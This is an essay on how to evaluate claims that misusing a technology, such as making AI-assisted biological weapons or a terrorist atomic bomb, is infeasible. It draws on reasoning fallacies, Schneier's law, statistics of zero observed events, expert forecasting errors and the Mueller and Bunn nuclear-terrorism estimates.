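# Claims that a technology is too hard for ordinary people to misuse, and how to judge them

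## What is being claimed, and where the reasoning goes wrong

When people fear that a new technology will help someone do serious harm, a common reply is that ordinary people could not manage it. An infeasibility claim is a claim that a given sort of person or group cannot carry out a given misuse. People have made such claims about breaking ciphers, hacking computers and building atomic bombs, and recently about making biological weapons with the help of AI. A government deciding whether to restrict a tool, or a company deciding whether to release one, has to judge whether the claim is true and how long it will stay true.

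The dispute is older than AI. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, compared it with a 1995 debate in which US lawmakers considered banning bomb-making instructions from the internet. She noted that homemade bombs had by then killed hundreds of people, whereas biological weapons made with AI were still hypothetical.

### Five things left open

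In April 2026, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to the world's finest clocks and asked whether a "do-it-yourself person" could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. He was speaking to the New York Times for a report that also ran in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The implied claim is that an amateur could not make a dangerous virus, even with a chatbot's advice.

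Amateurs do take watches apart and put them back together. In the Horological Society of New York's *Horology 101*, a two-hour class that costs $250 and requires no previous experience, students dismantle and reassemble a mechanical movement. *Re-appreciating Horology* (2018), published on the site of The Hour Glass, the watch retailer that hosted the class, is a beginner's account of a four-hour version. Two watchmakers explained each step, showed diagrams on a screen, named the right tool and checked everyone's work before moving on. At the end the balance spring moved again. The writer admitted to being too scared to try it alone, and the class left out lubrication, which is a separate skill. So the answer to Palacios's question is yes if the amateur has a teacher, but quite possibly no otherwise. It also depends on whether the watch only has to tick or has to be properly serviced.

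None of this makes it likely that an amateur could produce a virus. A watch class has willing teachers, suitable tools and a mechanism that visibly starts when the work is right, and a person planning a crime may have none of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists faulty analogy among the standard errors of reasoning, in which the two things compared are too unlike to support the conclusion. That objection applies both to using the watch to argue that amateurs would fail and to using the watch class to argue that they could succeed.

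The watch example does show how much the original question leaves open. A "do-it-yourself person" might be a teenager who has never studied biology or a trained technician working at home, and Palacios said that AI in the hands of experienced people did concern him. "Success" is just as vague, because it could mean producing an agent or harming people with it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Matsakis that each step of the undertaking requires different, highly trained experts. That is a serious argument against one person completing every step, but a weaker one against one person completing a single step.

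The help available also matters, including written instructions, paid services and software as well as teachers. So does how often the actor must succeed. People often say "cannot" when they mean "hardly ever", and the difference matters more as more people try. The per-attempt success rate is the chance that one serious attempt by a given kind of actor succeeds, and the actor pool is the number of people or groups able and willing to make a serious attempt. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand and each member of the pool makes one independent attempt. With a pool of 20, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 2%. With a pool of 2,000, it is about 86%, although each member's chance is the same.

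Most infeasibility claims also lack a date. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in a newsletter reprinted as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), wrote that physical laboratory work "will remain necessary for the foreseeable future". That prediction has no year by which to test it. It is also weaker than an infeasibility claim, because work can be necessary and still be within an untrained person's ability.

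With all five parts filled in, the claim behind the watch question might read:

> Someone with no laboratory training, working alone with published instructions, commercial suppliers and a public chatbot but no experienced colleague, will produce a working sample of a dangerous virus in fewer than one in a thousand serious attempts made before the end of 2028.

The rate and the year are illustrations, and Palacios might choose others. But a critic can now dispute a specific part of the claim and look for evidence about it. Replacing the lone beginner with two biology graduates, or the missing colleague with a paid adviser, makes it a different claim, and evidence for the original may not apply.

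### From "I cannot" to "nobody can"

Many claims that something is infeasible start from the speaker's own failure. Someone tries a thing and gives up, or thinks it over and sees no way to do it. From the fact that they can't do it now, they conclude that nobody will be able to do it before whatever date they have in mind, or, often, that nobody ever will.

The gap between the two is wide. The premise concerns one person with one set of skills, a limited amount of patience and the tools of the day. The conclusion takes in people with other skills, people prepared to spend years on the problem and people who will have tools that do not yet exist. One failure cannot establish a statement about all of them, while a single success would refute it. (Palacios does not make this mistake. He knows the work from the inside, and his argument is that it demands more than a beginner has.)

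This inference closely resembles two fallacies that philosophers named long ago. In the argument from personal incredulity, a speaker rejects something because "I cannot see how" it could be true. The argument from ignorance is broader and treats a statement as false because nobody has proved it true, or as true because nobody has proved it false. John Locke described an early form in 1690, in which a debater demands that an opponent either accept a proof or supply a better one. ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance* quotes Locke's reply that another man is not proved right "because I know not a better". In arguments about misuse, the demand becomes "tell me how it could be done, or admit that it can't". This demand is hard to meet because anyone who knows a method has good reason not to reveal it.

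Still, failing to find something can be good evidence that it does not exist. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, held that the textbook examples of this argument are weak rather than unsound. Hinton (2018), in *Informal Logic*, likewise held that the argument fails as a strict deduction but may or may not be good as provisional reasoning.

Its strength depends on the search. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, borrow the example of a railway timetable. If the timetable does not give Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, a traveller can safely conclude that the train does not stop there, because timetables list all the stops. Their mathematics, which they set out for tests of whether a drug is toxic, carries over to infeasibility. Let h be the probability, before anyone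 looks, that a workable method exists, and let n be the chance that the search would find such a method if there were one. If the search never mistakes a useless method for a workable one, Bayes' theorem gives

P(no method exists, given that none was found) = (1 − h) / [(1 − h) + (1 − n)h].

With even odds at the start, h is 0.5. If a search that would catch nine in ten workable methods then finds none, the probability of infeasibility rises from 50% to 91%. If the search would catch only one in twenty, the probability rises to 51%. An afternoon's thought by someone outside the field is probably closer to the second search, and the formula does not include how confident the speaker feels afterwards.

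People seem to discount a source when they can see that it is unreliable. Hahn and her colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate how convincing arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21, a much larger gap than that between positive and negative arguments (4.53 against 4.27). People find their own failure harder to discount, perhaps because it does not feel to them like an unreliable source.

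### Schneier's law

Makers of ciphers have long been prone to this error. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early computing machines, discussed it in his 1864 memoirs, in a chapter excerpted in MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*. He wrote that everyone even slightly acquainted with deciphering is strongly convinced "that he is able to construct a cipher which nobody else can decipher". He had noticed that cleverer people held this conviction more deeply, and he admitted that he had held it himself for many years.

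Babbage and Davies Gilbert, a president of the Royal Society, once compared ciphers that each thought unbreakable. They had invented the same one, and both took this as confirmation that it was secure. Many years later, while explaining the cipher to a friend, Babbage glimpsed a possible way to break it. The friend dismissed the doubt, so Babbage asked him for a message in the cipher and broke it. Gilbert's agreement was very weak evidence that the cipher was secure, because neither man had looked where the weakness was.

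The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) gave the idea its modern wording in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He wrote that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can make "an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard, he added, to make one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way to prove that is to have the best cryptographers spend those years on it. The writer Cory Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, named the idea Schneier's law and applied it to security systems of every kind, saying that any person can invent one "so clever that she or he can't think of how to break it". Schneier later wrote, in *Schneier's Law*, that people go wrong when they treat their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable.

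"Nobody can break this cipher" is an infeasibility claim, so the law describes the same fallacy. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) includes a story that shows how easily people overlook what such a claim leaves out. A client with no training in cryptography wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, the repaired version in two days, and then a third version. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis that the contract paid for, and the client was happy to have a secure algorithm at last. But he knew only that one small firm had not broken it in a working week. The standard ciphers of the time had been through hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis, which had a much better chance of finding a flaw. People continued to rely on home-made ciphers. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015)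 reported that two researchers had easily broken one in a protocol for electricity grids.

Schneier's remedy does not transfer well to weapons. A cryptographer can publish a cipher and invite the world to attack it, but nobody can responsibly invite the world to try making a pathogen, so claims about pathogens have to rest on thinner evidence. Once one person has broken a cipher and written the attack as software, everybody can use it. Success in a laboratory spreads less easily, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to put into written instructions. Schneier's law is a good reason to discount "I couldn't do it", but it gives no reason to think that every obstacle will be overcome.

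### Obstacles that stop everyone, and obstacles that wear away

Some arguments for infeasibility are sound because they rest on an obstacle that is the same for everyone. The clearest case is a mathematical proof. A one-time pad encrypts a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the content beyond its length, regardless of skill or computing power. Physical limits also apply to everyone. For example, nobody can build a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. A measured shortage can also support a sound argument. If a misuse requires a material that only a few guarded plants produce, a count of the plants and their stocks is relevant to every potential misuser, as long as the count stays accurate.

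Even a proof applies only to the system it is about. In the same 1998 newsletter, Schneier reviewed a TriStrata product that the press had been describing as a one-time pad. It did not use a one-time pad, so none of the proofs about one-time pads applied to it.

A barrier is anything that stops a would-be misuser: a law of nature, cost, materials, skill, secrecy or the risk of detection. People often treat these as one general difficulty, which makes claims that misuse is infeasible hard to check. Jetelina lists as an open question how much of the obstacle to making dangerous pathogens is knowledge and how much is bench skill, equipment or time for repeated attempts. Skill itself includes both easily learned techniques and expert judgment, and Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lumping the two together makes the barrier look higher than it is.

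The separation matters because most barriers can weaken through diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few specialists to many people through cheaper tools, published knowledge, kits, services or software. The New York Times report gives examples from biology: protocols once confined to scientific journals are now scattered across the internet, suppliers sell directly to the public, private laboratories take on outsourced work, and a chatbot can help to manage the logistics. Diffusion doesn't change laws of nature, but it can lower costs and reduce the skill a task requires, which can enlarge the actor pool and raise each actor's chance of success. Dozens of experts told the newspaper that AI and other recent advances had expanded the pool of people who could cause harm, yet most experts still thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely. These views are consistent, but they would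 seem contradictory to someone who made the opposite mistake of assuming that anything possible is likely.

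## What failed attempts and expert opinion show about other people's chances

Some claims that a misuse is infeasible are made after several people have seriously tried it and all failed. This is better evidence than one person's failure to think of a method. How much it proves depends largely on how many people tried, and strong evidence takes more failures than most people would guess.

### How high the success rate could still be

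Let p be the per-attempt success rate and let n now stand for the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A high success rate makes a long run of failures unlikely, and statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce the observed run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

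95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still open | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | does not apply |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Surgeons use the same arithmetic to estimate the risk of serious complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

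The previous section discussed the claim that fewer than one in a thousand serious attempts by a lone beginner would succeed. Supporting that from failures alone would require observing about 3,000 attempts without a success. Nobody is likely to observe that many attempts with dangerous viruses, so most of the support has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what the work involves.

A short run of failures is also what one would expect if the task were hard but feasible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes, but twenty attempts will all fail 82% of the time. Anyone who saw only those twenty failures would probably conclude that the task can't be done.

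Twenty failures without a success can't rule out a success rate of 14%, but this upper bound is easy to misread as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when an event hasn't occurred in n trials, which gives 2% for twenty failures. They also warn that combining several worst-case figures makes the result even more pessimistic, which matters when multiplying success rates for a chain of steps.

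With so little data, the answer depends heavily on what one had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and assuming that the new one is probably similar lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. In the same paper, several starting assumptions that are meant to be neutral give upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 13% after twenty trials without an event. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the success rate after seeing the same twenty failures, and they would do better to argue about their reasons for expecting success or failure than about the failures.

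### Which failures count

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent and alike. Twenty attempts by one person who is missing the same piece of knowledge each time provide little more evidence than one attempt. If twenty hobbyists fail, that is evidence about hobbyists with that year's tools, but much weaker evidence about trained technicians or about hobbyists five years later.

Failed attempts by people who gave up early are almost no evidence about other people's chances, and beginners are prone to give up early. In Billeter (2008), *Essays on Consumer Learning and New Product Adoption*, 48 people learned to trace a star while seeing their hand only in a mirror. They predicted how many stars they would complete in four five-minute rounds, practised for two minutes, and then predicted again. Across nine experiments, with tasks that included T-shirt folding and using an unfamiliar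 keyboard layout, Billeter found that people were overconfident before they tried the task. As soon as they had tried it, they underestimated how fast they would improve, even when they were told about this error.

So a person who says "I tried it and it's hopeless" may be at the stage of learning when people are most pessimistic. But these were harmless tasks that people could practise repeatedly and see their results immediately. A beginner in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out that something went wrong, and may never find out why.

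People also argue from the time that has passed without a catastrophe, rather than from failed attempts. Geer (2015), writing about computer security, recalled imagining a member of the public who tells the worriers that if a digital catastrophe "was all that likely it would have happened by now". Thirty years without a catastrophe put a 95% upper bound of about one in ten on the yearly rate, if conditions have stayed the same. But we can infer little from those years about the success rate per attempt unless we know how many people tried. If nobody tried, any success rate is possible.

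### Why the best performers matter more than the average

For a rare and harmful act, the number of people skilled enough to succeed matters far more than the average person's chances. That number can change enormously while the average person still has almost no chance. Most people picture someone average when they imagine an "ordinary person" attempting something difficult, so they can miss such a change.

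Suppose that skill at some task follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, as adult height roughly does. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the mean. If the task takes skill four standard deviations above the mean, about 32 people in a million can do it. If better tools reduce the requirement to three, about 1,350 in a million can, roughly 43 times as many, even though the average person still fails.

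A test on randomly chosen people would probably miss the change. A group of twenty has less than one chance in a thousand of including anybody who qualifies when the bar is at four standard deviations, and still less than a 3% chance when it is at three. Researchers would almost certainly record twenty failures both before and after the new tools arrived.

Even a small improvement that lowers the bar by half a standard deviation, from 4 to 3.5 above the mean, multiplies the number of qualified people by about seven. The multiplier shrinks as the task gets easier. Lowering the bar from one standard deviation above the mean to the mean itself only triples the number, because so many people could already do the task.

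These figures come from an assumed curve, though, and nobody has measured skill at making weapons four standard deviations out. Real populations include trained people, whom a single bell curve leaves out. Suppose one person in a hundred is trained, and the trained group's average skill is three standard deviations above everyone else's. Then about 1,600 people in a million clear the higher bar, not 32, and nearly all of them are trained. Lowering the bar by one standard deviation multiplies that number by about four instead of 43. In this population, the single-curve calculation would have badly understated how many people could already do the task and badly overstated the factor by which the tools increased that number.

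In the model, skill is also a single quantity with a sharp cut-off. A real undertaking may need several unrelated skills, and few people are exceptional at all of them, although a group can combine its members' strengths. Skill also changes over time, so someone well below the cut-off today may be above it after two years of practice.

Above all, the danger depends on how many people have both the skill and the intent to cause harm. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and one in a million would seriously attempt a particular atrocity, whatever their ability. If the atrocity requires skill four standard deviations above the mean, about 3,200 adults have the skill, and the expected number who also have the intent is 0.003. If it requires only three, 135,000 have the skill, and the expected number with both rises to 0.135. The danger has grown 43-fold, but there is still probably nobody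 who is both able and willing. Quoting only the 135,000 would therefore be very misleading.

The calculation assumes that skill and intent are unrelated, which may be wrong. People who know they are capable may be more inclined to try, which would make the danger greater than the calculation suggests. Or people with rare skills may have good careers and a lot to lose, while those who try are mostly people who misjudge their own ability. Only evidence about actual offenders can settle this.

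### When experts say "impossible"

Few attempts are on record for most feared misuses, so people turn to experts. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, thought scientists were poor judges of impossibility. His first law, as niemtec words it in *Arthur C Clarke's three laws of forecasting*, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and "very probably wrong" when calling something impossible.

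Clarke gave his reasons in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which grew out of essays for Playboy, according to his foreword, reproduced in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025). He distinguished two errors. In a failure of nerve, experts have the facts they need but will not accept the conclusion they support. His example, in a chapter that appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered, and experts do not allow for that possibility.

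Clarke's law is a witty and useful warning, but he did not base it on a count of cases. People remember experts' famous mistakes more than they remember the scientists who correctly called perpetual motion impossible. The law is also about what anyone might ever do, rather than what most people can do. Newcomb was wrong about flight, yet most people still can't fly an aeroplane. An expert who wrongly calls something impossible can still be right that ordinary people will not manage it.

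Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave the best-known example of an expert's dismissal on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. In the version quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he said that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Reports soon dropped this qualification. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal Nature, reported only that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

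Rutherford's qualified claim was right. Physicists at his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each hit released a great deal of energy. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. Even with protons accelerated through a million volts, the reactions released less than a millionth of the energy that went into the beam.

Without it, Rutherford was wrong within a decade. At the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons, and less than seven years later the United States had atomic bombs. Other eminent physicists had been just as doubtful. According to Badash and colleagues, Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of practical energy seemed.

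The Soviet physicist Lev Landau made the most useful comment from those years. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau judged the known methods much as Rutherford did, but he also named the discovery that would overturn the judgement. Rutherford came close to doing the same in 1936, when he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them with little energy.

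The experts of the 1930s judged known methods well but were much worse at judging methods that nobody had found yet. If the same holds in biology, a virologist's opinion that beginners cannot do something deserves a lot of weight when it concerns today's methods and less when it concerns the next ten years.

### Why experts misjudge beginners

Research suggests that experts underestimate how hard tasks are for beginners, which is a reason not to infer from Clarke's law that whatever an expert calls hard is really easier. In 1999 the psychologist Pamela Hinds published experiments in which people predicted how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and deleting a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Billeter's summary of the work adds that experts' predictions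 were less accurate than those of other novices. Hinds's explanation was that experts do not recall how difficult they found the early stages.

Learning even a few facts can distort such judgements. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports an experiment in which 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. In each round, they answered each question, saw the correct answer and estimated how many other people would know it without studying. As the students learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate overall, and they got worse at telling which questions other people would find hard. Tullis and Feder's explanation is that struggling with a question is a sign that others will too, and the students lost that sign once they knew the answers. Earlier studies they review found that neither warnings nor rewards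 removed this kind of bias.

Voicemail and trivia are very different from laboratory work, so these results can't show how inaccurate a virologist's estimate would be. But they suggest that an expert may misjudge both which step would stop a beginner and how long the whole task would take. A newcomer might fail for months at a routine that an experienced scientist performs without thinking.

Experts can also err in the opposite direction. Bilalić et al. (2008), who studied chess players, describe an argument that experts may fail on problems that novices solve, because their knowledge makes it hard to adapt when a task calls for a new approach. An expert who knows the proper way to do something may not consider a cruder way that would be good enough for a criminal.

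No standard correction therefore applies to an expert's estimate, and it is more useful to ask what the person is expert in. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* describes expertise as learned links between cues and outcomes, with feedback as the visible result of acting on them. A virologist gets that feedback on experiments, but rarely on predictions about what untrained strangers can do. Someone who teaches beginners in a laboratory gets much more of it, although their students have a teacher and a would-be criminal may not. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, favour a definition of expertise that goes beyond reputation to include superior performance that the expert can reproduce, because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without ever making predictions that match reality. Few experts on misuse have a record of such performance,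 though researchers can now compare some forecasts of AI-assisted laboratory work with the results of trials.

### Secrecy and interest

Even an expert with excellent judgement may not say what they think. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford's dismissals of atomic energy were a deliberate policy "to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon, according to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Two of Rutherford's other remarks give this some support. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was more than idle chatter. They explain the moonshine remark more simply, as irritation at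 wild speculation, and nobody who heard the speech could have known which explanation was right.

Badash and colleagues conclude that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was the only person who seriously considered a nuclear chain reaction before the discovery of fission. He kept the idea secret, so the public debate about whether atomic energy was feasible did not include the most relevant idea.

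Secrecy can make a reported failure to find a method much weaker evidence. In the previous section's example, a thorough search that found no method raised the probability of infeasibility from 50% to 91%. If half of the experts who found a method would say that there was none, a report of failure would raise the probability to only 65%. Secrecy can also make a sound claim less convincing. An expert who knows from classified work why a method fails may be unable to explain the reason and can only ask the public to trust the claim.

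Money, status and policy also give people reasons to lean one way. Companies that sell a tool and scientists who fear restrictions on their research, for example, benefit when the public thinks misuse is hard. The American physicist Robert Millikan, who led Caltech, attacked talk of atomic explosions in the years before Rutherford's speech, partly because he worried about public support for science. He wrote that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

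Some people gain when a technology seems easy to develop or misuse. Alarming and amazing stories sell newspapers. One newspaper quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* announced that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electrical power 160 times. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was more hopeful than most about getting energy from accelerators while MIT was building a ten-million-volt generator. Today, public worry benefits firms that sell defences and researchers seeking funding for them. An AI company can have reasons to lean either way, since it wants customers to think its models are powerful but doesn't want regulators to think they are dangerous.

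Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Millikan had real data: measurements of atomic masses showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and these make up less than 1% of all matter. His mistake, as Badash and colleagues point out, was to overlook that even 1% of the earth's crust is a very large amount of material. (He also missed fusion, in which light atoms release energy by joining.) Knowing that he wanted to protect the reputation of science would not have revealed his mistake about quantity, which can be found by examining his argument.

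### Questions for an expert who says it cannot be done

An expert can answer most of the following without describing a dangerous method.

- Do you mean that nobody can do this, or that beginners can't? What help are you assuming they have, and until what year would you stand by the answer?
- Would you put the chance per serious attempt nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million? Both sound like "impossible" in conversation.
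- How many people have seriously tried, and how long did they keep at it? Would you have heard if one of them had succeeded?
- Have you watched untrained people attempt this kind of work, or are you reasoning from your own experience? Did you write down a prediction first, and how close was it?
- What kind of barrier stops them? If it is skill, could they hire someone who has it?
- What discovery, product or service would change your mind? Landau could answer this in 1934. An expert who can't think of anything should be able to point to a law of nature or some other barrier that is the same for everyone.
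- If you did know of a way, would you tell me? An honest expert may well say no, and the listener should then give less weight to the original "it can't be done".
- Who would be pleased by your answer, and does any of them pay you?

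## Multiplying the steps: the terrorist atomic bomb

Experts asked what prevents people from misusing a technology may list many steps that a misuser would have to get right. Multiplying the chances of success at each step can give a very small probability of overall success. The American political scientist John Mueller did this for a terrorist atomic bomb, and his calculation is probably the strongest numerical argument that a feared misuse is close to impossible.

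### Twenty barriers

Mueller set out the calculation in *The Atomic Terrorist*, a paper he presented at the University of Chicago in January 2008. He analyzed the plot he considered most likely, in which a group obtains nuclear material that a state has made, builds a crude bomb and takes it to a city. He listed twenty barriers, all of which the group would have to overcome. They concern getting the material and escaping with it, recruiting a skilled team that stays loyal and keeps quiet, building a device that works, and moving it and setting it off.

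If a terrorist group has an even chance at each barrier, its chance of passing all twenty is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Mueller thought even odds favoured the terrorists. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, which he found more realistic, the group's chance of passing them all is 1 in 3,486,784,401.

Even a hundred attempts at the more generous odds would have only about 1 chance in 10,000 of producing a success. Mueller added that defenders learn from failed attempts, so later groups would probably face worse odds than the first.

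The argument is attractive because Mueller can grant that terrorists might well pass any single barrier and still conclude that they will almost certainly not pass them all.

### Bunn's 29%

Two years earlier, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, had used similar arithmetic in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) and reached a very different result. He built an event tree, a model that splits an undertaking into steps and multiplies together the chance of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

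He assumed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some chance, and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on the black market, or a gift from a state. Multiplying the chance that a group picks a route by the chance that the route works gives that route's share of the chance of getting the material:

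| Route | Group picks it | It works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The four shares add up to 20%.

Bunn then allowed a 40% chance of turning the material into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, and the chance of at least one attack is

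- in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034
- in a decade: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29.

Bunn called these inputs one plausible estimate and invited readers to use their own. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the bomb cuts the figure for the decade to 8%. The evidence behind the inputs is thin. Bunn rated the black market a likely route partly because al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had both tried it, but neither is known to have obtained what it wanted. He conceded that a 20% chance of success on that route might seem too high.

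Bunn's estimate of 5.6% per attempt is almost 59,000 times Mueller's, which is roughly one in a million. Bunn multiplied probabilities for three stages and Mueller for twenty, and the table shows how much the number of stages affects the result.

| Chance at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 59,049 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million |
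| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

To reach 5.6% over twenty equal steps, a group would need about an 87% chance at each. So the two men could agree on every step and still differ this much if one thought a capable group would pass a typical barrier half the time and the other thought it would pass about 87% of the time. Repeated attempts widen the gap. At 80% per step, a hundred independent attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success, compared with Mueller's 1 in 10,000.

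Other estimates were higher than Bunn's. Graham Allison, also at Harvard and a former US assistant secretary of defense, wrote in a 2004 book that, in his best judgment, a terrorist nuclear attack on a great city within a decade was more likely than not if governments stayed "on autopilot". Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that the chance was 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. The post's author had co-written an article on how terrorists might build a bomb and was worried about the threat, but would have put the yearly chance at about a tenth of Garwin's figure.

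### How hard would the bomb be to build?

Many sceptics would reject Bunn's 40% for construction. In 2002 the security chief of Russia's atomic energy agency said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to make a bomb, even if they had nuclear material. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, reply that such claims confuse producing the material with building a bomb from it. Producing the material is so hard that a terrorist group almost certainly could not do it. Iraq spent billions of dollars on this task, and the US Department of Defense put it at 90% of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. A group that stole the material would avoid that work. It would also need only one crude device, whereas a state wants weapons that are safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or an aircraft.

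Several official US studies, the first in 1977, concluded that a small group with the nuclear material might be able to build a crude bomb. A government experiment in the 1960s, in which young physicists designed one on paper, supports that conclusion. Later, Senator Joe Biden asked the three US nuclear weapons laboratories whether such a group could do it. They said yes, and within a few months they had built a device, complete except for the nuclear material, from parts that anyone could legally buy. Because these laboratories employ some of the most experienced bomb designers in the world, their success is good evidence that the parts are available but much weaker evidence of what a terrorist team could do with them.

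Bunn and Wier acknowledge that nothing known about al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo suggested that either had assembled the necessary capabilities. Al-Qaeda reportedly judged its own attempt to make nerve gas a waste of effort and money. Bunn and Wier conclude that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could try, but that there are "few grounds for confidence" that a sophisticated group with the material would fail. This is a good answer to "absolutely impossible", but it doesn't establish a 40% chance. Someone who put the chance at 5% could accept every fact in their article.

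### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying is legitimate as long as each number is the chance of passing a step for a group that has already passed all the earlier ones:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given steps 1 to n − 1).

This holds even if the steps aren't independent. Estimating every step for a typical group is a mistake, because a group that has already passed ten barriers probably isn't typical.

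In a hypothetical set of a hundred groups, one capable group has a 90% chance of passing each barrier, and each of the others has a 49.6% chance. The average chance at each barrier is still 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a randomly chosen group a one in a million chance of passing them all. The correct figure is about 1 in 820, and nearly all of it comes from the capable group. A group that has reached the eleventh barrier has about an 80% chance of being the capable one, and therefore an 82% chance of passing that barrier.

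Steps are correlated in this way whenever one cause affects several of them. At every stage, a gifted organiser improves a group's chances and an informer ruins them.

Uncertainty about the true odds has a similar effect. An analyst who is 99% sure that all groups have a 49.6% chance per step, but allows a 1% chance that all of them have 90%, should also put a single attempt's chance of success at about 1 in 820. Over many attempts, the two cases give different results. If the hundred groups of mixed ability each try once, the chance of at least one success is about 12%. If all hundred are alike and the analyst doesn't know which kind they are, it is only about 1%, because in the likelier case every attempt is almost hopeless. Estimates for many attempts therefore depend on whether the analyst is unsure which groups are good or how hard the task is for everyone.

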